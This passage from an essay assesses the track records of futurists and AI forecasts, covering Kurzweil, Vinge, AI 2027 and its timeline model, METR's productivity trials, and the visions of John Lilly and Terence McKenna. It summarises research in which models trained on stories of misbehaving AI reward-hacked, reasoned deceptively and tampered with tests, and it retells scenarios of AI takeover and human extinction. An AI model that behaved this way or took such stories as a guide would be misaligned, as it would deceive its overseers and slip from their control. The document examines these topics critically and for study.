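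Scoring these predictions takes judgment, even with Arb's rules. In 1950 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery, "yours when you pay for it". Arb's scorer took this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong. In the comments on Karnofsky's article, a reader argued that Heinlein meant only that the technology would exist if somebody paid for it, which is arguably true. The reader and the scorer did not settle the matter. In another case, the reader persuaded the scorer to withdraw a "correct". In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that matched Arb's.

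### What an informed contemporary would have said

Karnofsky thinks these records look fine. He calls the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless, and thinks forecasts about transformative AI deserve more trust because people have put far more work into them. He argues that the AI forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. Luu thinks the futurists he reviewed did badly. From Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, he scored those who had made sufficiently precise predictions for dates that had passed. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu did not score Kaku's many statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whatever happens.

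The assessments disagree partly because they scored different people. Futurists may become famous more for boldness than for accuracy, and boldness lowers a score. Karnofsky's choice of the Big Three could bias his sample the other way, since one commenter pointed out that science fiction may become classic partly because its predictions held up.

Neither of them has a baseline, which is a bigger problem than the choice of people. A score of 45% would be excellent if informed people at the time had given those predictions a 20% chance on average, but poor if they had given them 60%. Karnofsky admits that he has no such benchmark and relies on how hard the predictions look. Arb's difficulty ratings are an attempt at one, but the scorers already knew what had happened, and hindsight can make a brave prediction look obvious. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, also describes smirking at claims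 from the 1950s and then realizing that they had come true under another name.

The missing evidence may exist in a few old copies of Kurzweil's book. One of Armstrong's readers remembered noting in the margins of his, in high school, which predictions he believed. A few hundred such copies from 1999 would show how much Kurzweil knew that his readers did not.

A baseline matters less for testing calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster is less sure about harder questions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, calls one of the most respected products of professional futurism. A later study judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate, but on Muehlhauser's reading Kahn and Wiener were 90% to 95% confident in them. At 90%, their average Brier score would be 0.45,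 much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance. Karnofsky rightly replies that people can be overconfident and still have something useful to say, but the result does mean that readers should ignore how sure a futurist sounds.

His inference from these records to transformative AI is weaker, because correctly predicting that phones would have screens is poor evidence that someone can foresee machines that take over scientific research. Two people have predicted when such machines will arrive.

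### The dates Good and Vinge gave

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. He was looking about 35 years ahead, and more than 60 years have now passed. The forecast is clear enough to score, but the penalty depends on what probability he meant by "more probable than not". Under the Brier score, the penalty would be 0.26 if he meant 51%, barely worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and 0.64 if he meant 80%.

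Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, but a fair reading is that he thought there was about a 90% chance it would arrive between those dates. He was right about the early limit, since no such intelligence existed by 2005.

Whether Vinge's late limit holds depends on what counts as superhuman intelligence. Skill at a single task can't be enough, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, which would have made Vinge wrong within four years. He also allowed for people who become superhuman by working closely with computers, and an enthusiast could claim that an engineer with a good AI assistant already qualifies. That reading would make the forecast true without any of the upheaval Vinge was writing about. A reasonable test is whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system working without human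 direction does practically all intellectual work, including AI research, better than the best experts. With anything less, people would still be in charge of technical progress.

By that test, Vinge's prediction has not yet succeeded or failed. AI systems now do some AI research, but people still supervise it. The group forecasts are some evidence against his prediction. Even the Metaculus date for general AI is almost two years after his window closes, and it is for a system less capable than the test requires.

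If superintelligence arrives in 2033, Vinge's forecast should be scored as a three-year miss, made 37 years before its deadline. His admirers will want to call him essentially correct, just as Kurzweil says a machine that passed the Turing test in 2033 would vindicate him even though he had lost his bet with Mitchell Kapor. Even with the miss, Vinge's forecast would have been far more useful to anyone planning in 1993 than the belief that nothing of the sort could happen for centuries.

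### Habits that went with better records

Luu found that the worst predictors applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew little about the particular subject. Kurzweil's big idea is that information technology improves exponentially, and Luu shows him distorting facts to fit it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Alvin Toffler made a similar mistake in *Future Shock* (1970), which relied on the rapid growth of world population just after the growth rate had peaked.

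The people Luu rates highly, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their own field in great detail and learned from their mistakes. This is suggestive, but Luu picked them from memory because he already knew they had done well, and others with the same habits may have failed unnoticed. Microsoft's leaders could also help bring about the future they predicted. The economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect score in the review, mostly from betting against other people's rash claims. That is a good way to win bets, but someone who always bets on little change will be wrong when a rare, large change happens.

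Anyone can keep an honest record of their predictions. Kurzweil's review of his own is very long, but he spends much of it arguing that critics misread him. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, extending to 2050. A year later, Brooks (2019) reprinted them with his original comments unchanged, so readers can see what he thought before he knew the outcomes. He also added a column of updates and promised to repeat the exercise every year.

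Predictions about what a technology can do should also be judged separately from predictions about what people will do with it. Kurzweil says that only the cost and capacity of information technology are predictable, not which products will win, yet many of his predictions are about products and habits. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019. The technology was ready by then, but people preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic. In Arb's figures, all three writers did better on what technology could do than on its effects on the economy and culture. *Futurism's Track Record*, which is based on its author's reading of old predictions rather than a systematic count, adds that futurists have usually judged what is feasible better than the educated opinion of their day, but expected it too soon. A futurist's claim that machines will one day do all intellectual work therefore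 deserves more weight than the predicted date, and the description of the society that follows deserves the least.

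## Scenario stories and first-hand testimony from AI developers

A scenario joins its predictions into a story in which each event helps cause the next. Readers therefore tend to accept or reject it as a whole, whereas they can score a list like Kurzweil's one prediction at a time. The best-known recent example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025 and describes, month by month, how an AI company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project counted almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks.

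### How the authors made *AI 2027*

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. In it, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted training runs costing $100 million and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges that he also got things wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked on the new scenario, so he was not a neutral judge.

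Kokotajlo and three colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with mid-2025 and asking what would follow. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging.

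In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, Agent-2 triples it in January 2027, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The story has one ending in which people slow down and keep control, and another in which they race ahead and the machines replace them.

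The title misled some readers. The authors later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot. For example, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive in a different year.

### Five likely steps can make an unlikely story

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it probably won't come true even though each step is likely. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11%. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable.

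People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments on this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Then they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

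Professionals made the same mistake about the future. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The hypothetical invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and the more specific event seemed more than three times as likely.

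People make this error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of participants made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 worlds that begin with Agent-1 and estimate how many reach Agent-4 by September 2027.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, applied the lesson of the Linda problem to the darker ending. He supposed this ending required eight unlikely conditions, gave each a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous but didn't derive it. At 50% each, the result is 0.4%, and at 80% it is 17%. For simplicity, he also assumed the conditions were independent, although a company that had built superhuman programmers would be much more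 likely to build superhuman researchers.

Even a correct product would give only the probability of that particular story. There are many other ways for AI to transform the world or escape human control, and estimating the chance of either outcome requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen. Marcus's argument about the date is stronger. He argues that a delay in any one step delays every step after it, and he lists promises that weren't met on time, such as driverless cars, which people in 2012 expected to be everywhere by 2017.

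### Why write scenarios at all

In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through the details produces specific hypotheses. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Players may discover that they would run out of something they had assumed they would have, even though nobody expects the war to follow the game.

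In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that working on the scenario persuaded him that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. That expectation looks fairly accurate, since models had begun to find unknown flaws in important software by the spring of 2026. A survey about the date of superintelligence would not have produced this kind of conclusion.

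Concrete stories also prompt people to state their disagreements. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and responds with a rival forecast, in which AI is still not meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that he hoped many more people would write scenarios. A dozen incompatible ones would also protect readers against the conjunction error, because it is hard to believe one future is inevitable right after reading a convincing account of another.

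A story can thus be useful even if it is false, as Terence McKenna claimed of his own date for the end of history. But usefulness is only a reason to publish a story, so readers who want to know whether to believe *AI 2027* have to look at the calculations behind it.

### The model behind the date

The authors supported their date with a model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version used METR's time horizon, but at an 80% success rate. It started from 15 minutes and estimated when the horizon would reach the length such a coder would need. Lifland put that length at ten years of human work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola put it at six weeks.

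A computational physicist who writes as Titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). He found that the forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time for all the doublings together was

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

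The horizon therefore became infinite in under four years, regardless of its starting value or the threshold the forecasters chose. The 1960 population formula has the same kind of finite-time singularity. When one reader of the code changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026.

A modeller can use such a curve for a few years without believing in the infinity, but must then justify its shape some other way. Titotal found two accelerating curves that fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He also found that the team's preferred method was supposed to use scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation used the team's own estimates instead of the fitted scores. A graph that the team shared as its prediction had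 not come from the model.

Lifland checked Titotal's critique for errors before it appeared, accepted several points and revised the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that Titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models, though its writer had already set the probability of the controversial curve to about zero in his own runs because it looked suspicious.

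Lifland didn't fully trust the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he moved his own to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The date in the story is best read as the judgment of a few well-informed people, one of whom has an excellent record in forecasting contests. The simulations added very little evidence to that judgment, though many readers probably thought they added a lot.

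### How its predictions have done so far

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that real progress, averaged by category, moved at about 65% of the speed in the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late, but its yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Real time horizons kept up with a typical run of the model but grew at only two-thirds of the pace in the mistaken graph.

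In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Some of the rise may come from dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fallen short of the forecast. The project counted the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss. In the story, China's leaders begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and steer most new chips to one giant site, and there is no sign that this has happened. The project's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

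This is a good record for a detailed story written in early 2025. Its authors also graded their predictions more strictly than Kurzweil graded his, and they published the individual scores. But they wrote the sections on 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending trends in computing power and benchmark scores, and they warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain because AI would by then be accelerating its own development. That acceleration makes it a singularity story, and almost none of the predicted dates for it have arrived. Someone who expected steady growth and no intelligence explosion could have earned similar grades.

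The authors' own dates moved later during 2025, then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep.

### What the builders report

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he wrote the scenario. People who still run AI companies have written about the Singularity too, which they believe has already begun.

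In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's head Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Although the metaphor implies that what comes next cannot be foreseen, he forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, so those who live through it will find each step ordinary. That would explain why daily life still feels normal, but it would also feel normal if no singularity were under way.

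Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that what was happening in AI did not feel normal to him. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that he felt "a sense of vertigo" when he looked at a graph of AI systems' combined scores on more than 40 tests. When he returned in late February from paternity leave that began in November 2025, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and only managed the AI that wrote it. An AI system could now read hundreds of papers and produce the kind of graphs that used to take him weeks. He compared Anthropic to a company of 40,000 people instead of 4,000, and asked himself, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?"

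Clark also predicted that by April 2027 people working with an AI system will have made a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, that by November 2027 companies run by AI will earn tens of millions of dollars, and that by December 2028 AI systems will be able to design their own successors. The forecast about companies is the easiest to check. The Nobel committee often waits decades to recognize a discovery, so the first forecast may be impossible to prove wrong for a very long time. Clark stated the forecasts flatly in the talk, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in the same month he put the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%.

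In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

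These people know things that outsiders don't, because they use models before release, see which training methods are working, and watch how their colleagues' jobs change. Clark's leave also gave him a rough before-and-after comparison. But a model in testing usually reaches the public within months, so their inside knowledge mostly helps them predict the near future. When Clark writes about 2028, he is extrapolating like everyone else. His vertigo is a response to how fast progress has been, and he would have felt it just as strongly if progress were about to level off.

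Their position may also distort what they see. Marcus calls stories of imminent superintelligence "practically marketing materials" for companies that need to raise enormous sums. If a chief executive would almost certainly announce that the takeoff had begun whether or not it had, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Evidence should count for more when the speaker gives something up to provide it, and a company gives up more by admitting outside evaluators than by publishing an essay. These companies also attract believers, as AGI research does. Those believers then work among colleagues who agree with them, and they use the tools more than almost anyone else.

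Insiders have made some bad forecasts. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Anthropic forecast AGI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting this forecast as failed if AI systems obviously can't automate AI research almost completely by the start of July 2027. The writer, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expects it to fail.

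### Feeling faster and being faster

Much of this testimony is about how much AI speeds up people's work. METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon measure, tested how accurately people can judge their own speedup.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded how long each task took.

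Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists whom METR asked for predictions had expected a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the saving the programmers believed they had made. They accepted less than half of the code the AI suggested, and spent time reading and correcting it.

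The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had unusually little to add. We therefore can't infer from the trial how much AI helps Anthropic's staff in late 2026. But it does show that capable people, judging their own work in a field they knew well, got even the direction of the effect wrong.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested the opposite. Programmers now seemed to work between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, depending on the group, though METR could not rule out no effect in either group. METR thought the true gain was larger, because people who relied on AI had become less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. A programmer's choice of tasks can also hide a gain. If AI doubles her speed on half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but she submits only the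 rest, the experiment will find no gain.

Estimates of the speed-up inside AI companies are much higher. In a survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times on average. The AI Futures Project thinks they probably exaggerate, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is two. This matters a great deal for forecasts. One of the project's newer methods takes the part of the speed-up above 1, assumes that it keeps doubling at a constant pace, and asks when the total will reach about 20, which it takes to be the level of an automated coder. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the waiting time is

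5 × log₂(19 / (s − 1)) months

where s is today's speed-up. If s is 2, as he believes, the wait is 21 months. If the staff are right and s is 4, it is 13 months. If s is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it is 44 months. Starting from August 2026, these give dates of September 2027, May 2028 and April 2030, and the only difference between them is how far one trusts people's sense of their own productivity.

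*AI 2027* was wrong on the same point. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario assumed too large a speed-up for early 2025 because it was published before the first METR trial came out.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Belief in a forecast can affect whether it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton described the classic case in 1948. A rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

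Marcus makes a similar accusation against *AI 2027*. Its authors want to slow the race to build superintelligence, but he argues that they help companies raise money by suggesting that superintelligence is near, and that their plot about China strengthens hawks in both the US and China. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objects that the story makes a frightening outcome look unavoidable and hides the points where people could still change course. The authors reply that they were trying to be accurate, not to recommend anything. They also wrote a second, more hopeful ending.

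Nobody has measured how much the story influenced anyone, and companies were spending heavily on AI before it appeared. The analogy with a bank run is also imperfect. A bank can fail simply because people believe it will, but belief can't make a training method work, even if it attracts money for chips and researchers. And if publicity were enough, China's leaders might have woken up to AI by the date given in the story. A warning can also frighten people into preventing what it describes. The criticism is therefore plausible for the speed of the race, but less so for whether superintelligence is possible at all.

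AI adds a route that Merton didn't have to consider. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories and essays about AI systems that deceive and overthrow people. A model could learn from these stories and essays how an AI is supposed to behave.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this in January 2025. They generated documents claiming that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The documents discussed the behavior but contained no examples of it. Models trained on them flattered users and reasoned deceptively more often, and sometimes tampered with the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most severe behaviors, though some milder effects could remain.

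A year later, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't eliminate them.

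The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing an answer in a test scenario differs from acting in the world. The researchers also added large numbers of documents, while *AI 2027* is a tiny fraction of a model's training data. One story is therefore unlikely to affect a model's behavior much, although thousands of similar ones might. If they do, developers could add accounts of AI systems that behave well, which seems better than asking people to stop writing warnings.

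## Visions of machine intelligence: John Lilly and Terence McKenna

*AI 2027* presents its story as invented. John Lilly, a neuroscientist, and Terence McKenna, a psychedelic writer, said that their stories came to them while they were on drugs. Visionary accounts can contain forecasts, and a forecast can turn out right whatever its origin. Both men gave dates, so readers can already check some of their claims.

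### The message in the isolation tank

Lilly had a successful scientific career before his visions. He developed a way to record electrical activity from a monkey's brain through 25 electrodes at once, and in 1952 he joined the US National Institute of Mental Health to extend this work. Two years later he built the first isolation tank, in which a person floats in warm water in darkness and silence. He wanted to know whether a brain with almost no outside stimulation would fall asleep, and found it stayed awake. He left the institute in the late 1950s to study communication with dolphins, and in 1964 he began taking LSD in the tank.

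In *The Scientist*, a memoir first published in 1978, Lilly (1997) describes moving on to ketamine, an anesthetic. In the early 1970s a young doctor injected him with it in a tank to treat a migraine. The pain seemed to move a few feet away from him, and he met "Beings" who told him to keep using the drug, which he did for thirteen months. At one point, according to DoubleBlind's *Was John C. Lilly a Genius or a Madman?*, he took 50 milligrams every hour, 22 hours a day, for three weeks.

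During one session Lilly received a message about the purpose of human life on Earth. It reads like a history written in the distant future. People consist mostly of water and carbon compounds, and live in a thin layer on the surface of a planet made largely of silicon, iron and nickel. In the mid-twentieth century they learned to form solid matter into computers, and a few of them imagined computers far more intelligent than people. Toward the end of the century they built machines that could think, reason and program themselves. They handed these machines more and more of society's problems, and then the mines and factories, so that the machines could make their own parts. Satellites, radio and cables connected the machines until nobody could control what went on inside them.

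The machines then merged into a single mind, the "solid-state entity". Moisture and dirty air damaged it, so its needs conflicted with those of living things. It moved people onto reservations and kept them away from its machinery, because it expected them to put their own survival first. By 2100 people lived only in domed cities, where the entity gave them air, water and food. In the twenty-third century it threw the atmosphere and the oceans into space. By the twenty-fifth century it could move the planet out of its orbit, and it eliminated the cities one by one until no people were left. A century later it was crossing the galaxy to meet others of its kind.

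| Date in the message | Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-twentieth century | People build computers and imagine smarter ones | True, but already past when Lilly wrote |
| Late twentieth century | Machines think, reason and program themselves | Did not happen on time |
| By 2100 | People live only in domed cities | Not yet due |
| Twenty-third century | The entity removes the air and oceans | Not yet due |
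| Twenty-fifth century | The entity can move the Earth; humans die out | Not yet due |
| Twenty-sixth century | The entity is in contact with others like it | Not yet due |

Only one of these claims is a forecast whose date has passed. In 2000 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no machine could reason well enough to take over programming from people. The forecast looks more accurate now that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, though people still supervise the work. A generous judge could say that it was right in substance but at least 25 years too early.

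The story is oddly slow. If machines could program themselves by 2000, Good's argument suggests that they might soon have become far more capable, yet Lilly's machines take a hundred years to confine people and several hundred more to get rid of them. His message therefore describes a takeover without an intelligence explosion, in which people lose control because they keep delegating. That could happen, and some present-day warnings about AI describe the same gradual handover.

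The later claims are hard to reconcile with physics. Lifting the atmosphere into space would take about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 60 years, and lifting the oceans would take about 16,000 years' worth. To finish in a century, the entity would need about 160 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. It might find that much energy, but its reason for removing the air and water is also doubtful. Removing the air would protect the machines from damp but also make it harder for them to get rid of heat.

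### What Lilly already knew

Most of what the message got right was available to Lilly before he took ketamine. Good's paper on machines that design better machines appeared in 1965. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defense computer link up and take control of humanity. Whether or not Lilly knew either work, the ideas were easy to come across. In *On ‘modified human agents’*, a historical study of Lilly's career, Williams (2019) finds themes from postwar science fiction and conspiracy novels throughout *The Scientist*. Lilly had taken fiction seriously from an early age, and by his own account he chose to study biology instead of physics after reading Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in 1934.

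His own research supplied even more. Williams describes an unpublished paper from the 1950s in which Lilly told an intelligence committee how to control human agents. Lilly treated a spy's brain as a device that collects, stores and delivers data, and suggested that electrodes could one day allow "master-slave controls directly of one brain over another". In the message, machines gain the sort of control over the whole human race that Lilly had once proposed for individual agents.

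Lilly was also familiar with the idea of a worldwide network. In the 1950s the US military was building huge computer and communication networks to warn of nuclear attack. In *Closed-World and Green-World Networks in the Work of John C. Lilly*, Shiga argues that Lilly's brain research and those networks were based on the same view of the world as a closed system that technology could control.

The message also uses Lilly's own vocabulary. In 1967 he finished a book that described people as programmed "biocomputers" that could learn to reprogram themselves, which he called self-metaprogramming, and the machines in the message learn to "self-metaprogram" too. *John Lilly, The Mind of the Dolphin, and Communication Out of Bounds* (Clarke, 2014) explains that another of his books from that year treats the brain as a computer that builds models of other minds. Researchers who worked on such ideas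 knew and respected Lilly, including Heinz von Foerster, the physicist behind the 1960 population formula. Von Foerster wrote to him of his "perpetual admiration" and enclosed five dollars for a copy of the book.

Lilly had also worked with a real computer, a small one that he used to analyze dolphin sounds, and had decided that he needed machines about ten times as fast. Operators at the time kept large computers in clean, air-conditioned rooms, and in the message this ordinary precaution becomes a reason to destroy the oceans.

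The vision's own contribution is therefore the domed cities, the airless planet and the journey through the galaxy, none of which is due for more than seventy years. The vision may also have supplied the machines' motive. Lilly's machines come into conflict with people because they need different surroundings and have the power to get them, not because they hate people. This is a more interesting reason for conflict than a robot rebellion, but anyone can assess the argument without having had the vision.

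### How far Lilly trusted the message

The vision left Lilly feeling more certain than his evidence justified. He took the message as a warning, and came to believe that solid-state civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy were manipulating communications on Earth. According to Williams, he attributed the killing of whales to their programming. During the Watergate scandal he watched the former attorney general Elliot Richardson give a televised speech, and decided that Richardson was one of their agents. When the electricity then went out, he took this as a sign that the entity was trying to stop him from understanding. In an unattributed passage quoted in *John C. Lilly, physician, pioneer, inventor, tripper*, he phones the White House to warn President Ford about "atomic energy and computers".

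Lilly recognized the problem himself. He wrote in *The Scientist* that during his year on ketamine his inner reality "became projected upon the outer reality". He had noticed something similar with LSD, which he thought could make a person in isolation become attached to any idea or hypothesis. In 1974 he had a bicycle accident while on another drug, PCP, and spent five days in a coma, during which guides told him about coming planetary catastrophes. In *John Lilly* (Hooper, 1983), an interview for *Omni* magazine, he said he couldn't decide whether this had been real or "just a projection of the damage to my body".

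His ordinary forecasts were poor as well. In 1961 he predicted that people would establish communication with another species "within the next decade or two", most likely a marine one. In 1983 he told Hooper that a human–dolphin dictionary was about five years away. Neither forecast came true in time, though this was the field he knew best. To trust his dates for the twenty-third century, readers would need a reason to think that his ketamine visions were more reliable than the forecasts he drew from his laboratory work.

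### How McKenna built the Timewave

McKenna's forecast has a single date, so it is easier to score than Lilly's. In the early 1970s he and his brother Dennis traveled into the Colombian jungle and took large amounts of psychedelic drugs, including psilocybin mushrooms. McKenna said that a higher intelligence, which he called the Logos, told him to look for a map of time in the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. His search led to Timewave Zero, a graph meant to show the rise and fall of "novelty" throughout history. By novelty he meant the creative force that produces new and more complex things, as opposed to habit, which repeats old ones.

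The mathematician Matthew Watkins studied the theory in the 1990s, and Watkins (2010) explains how McKenna made the graph:

1. The *I Ching* has 64 symbols called hexagrams. Each is a stack of six lines, and each line is either broken or unbroken. McKenna took them in their traditional order and counted how many lines change from one to the next. The first hexagram has six unbroken lines and the second has six broken ones, so the first number is 6. The next two are 2 and 4. Continuing in this way, and returning from the last hexagram to the first, gives 64 numbers.
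2. He repeated the list six times, stretched copies of it by various factors, and laid them over one another. This produced 384 data points (6 × 64), which form a jagged curve.
3. He added together versions of the curve at larger and larger scales. With one day for each data point, the basic curve lasts 384 days, which is close to 13 lunar months. A version 64 times as long lasts 24,576 days, or about 67.28 years, and the next lasts about 4,300 years. Peter Meyer, who wrote the Timewave software, later added smaller scales too.
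4. He took low points on the curve to mean high novelty. At one point the curve falls to zero, which he interpreted as infinite novelty.
5. He slid the whole curve back and forth along the timeline of history until its ups and downs seemed to match events. The zero point then gave the end date.

Many of McKenna's followers thought he had calculated the end date, and Watkins was disappointed to learn that he hadn't. The *I Ching* and the 384 numbers give only the shape of the curve, so McKenna had to choose where to place it on the calendar.

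Sliding a curve until it fits makes a good match easy to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a meaningless curve has a 1% chance of seeming to fit history at any one position. Someone who tries 300 independent positions has a 95% chance of finding at least one apparent fit. McKenna also chose how to stretch and combine the lists, and Watkins points out that someone else could have drawn an entirely different graph from the same hexagrams.

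The other half of the comparison was just as flexible, because McKenna had no way to measure novelty. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012) reports that the journalist John Horgan asked him in 1999 whether Nazi Germany had been novel. McKenna replied that it had served a useful purpose by forcing the twentieth century to deal with fascism. If a catastrophe can count as progress, almost any event can be made to match a dip in the curve. One day is also a strange basic unit for a graph of the whole universe, which existed for billions of years before the Earth began to turn.

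### From November to December

McKenna told Watkins that he had used the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 as an especially novel event and added one cycle of 67.28 years. That gives 16 November 2012, which would have been his 66th birthday. The date he made famous was 21 December 2012, when a long cycle of the Mayan calendar ends.

There are conflicting accounts of the change. According to one that Watkins cites, McKenna first found the best fit in mid-November, then learned about the Mayan date and moved the curve by a few weeks. But McKenna told Horgan that he had settled on 21 December before he knew about the Mayans, and called the match a "huge" coincidence.

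The order matters because agreement between two methods is evidence only if they are independent. If McKenna moved his date to match the calendar, their agreement is not evidence for the date. Even if he did not, the Mayan calendar had no known record of predicting anything. In either case, his fit to history was too loose to pick out a day, since it allowed the end date to move by five weeks.

### The Watkins objection

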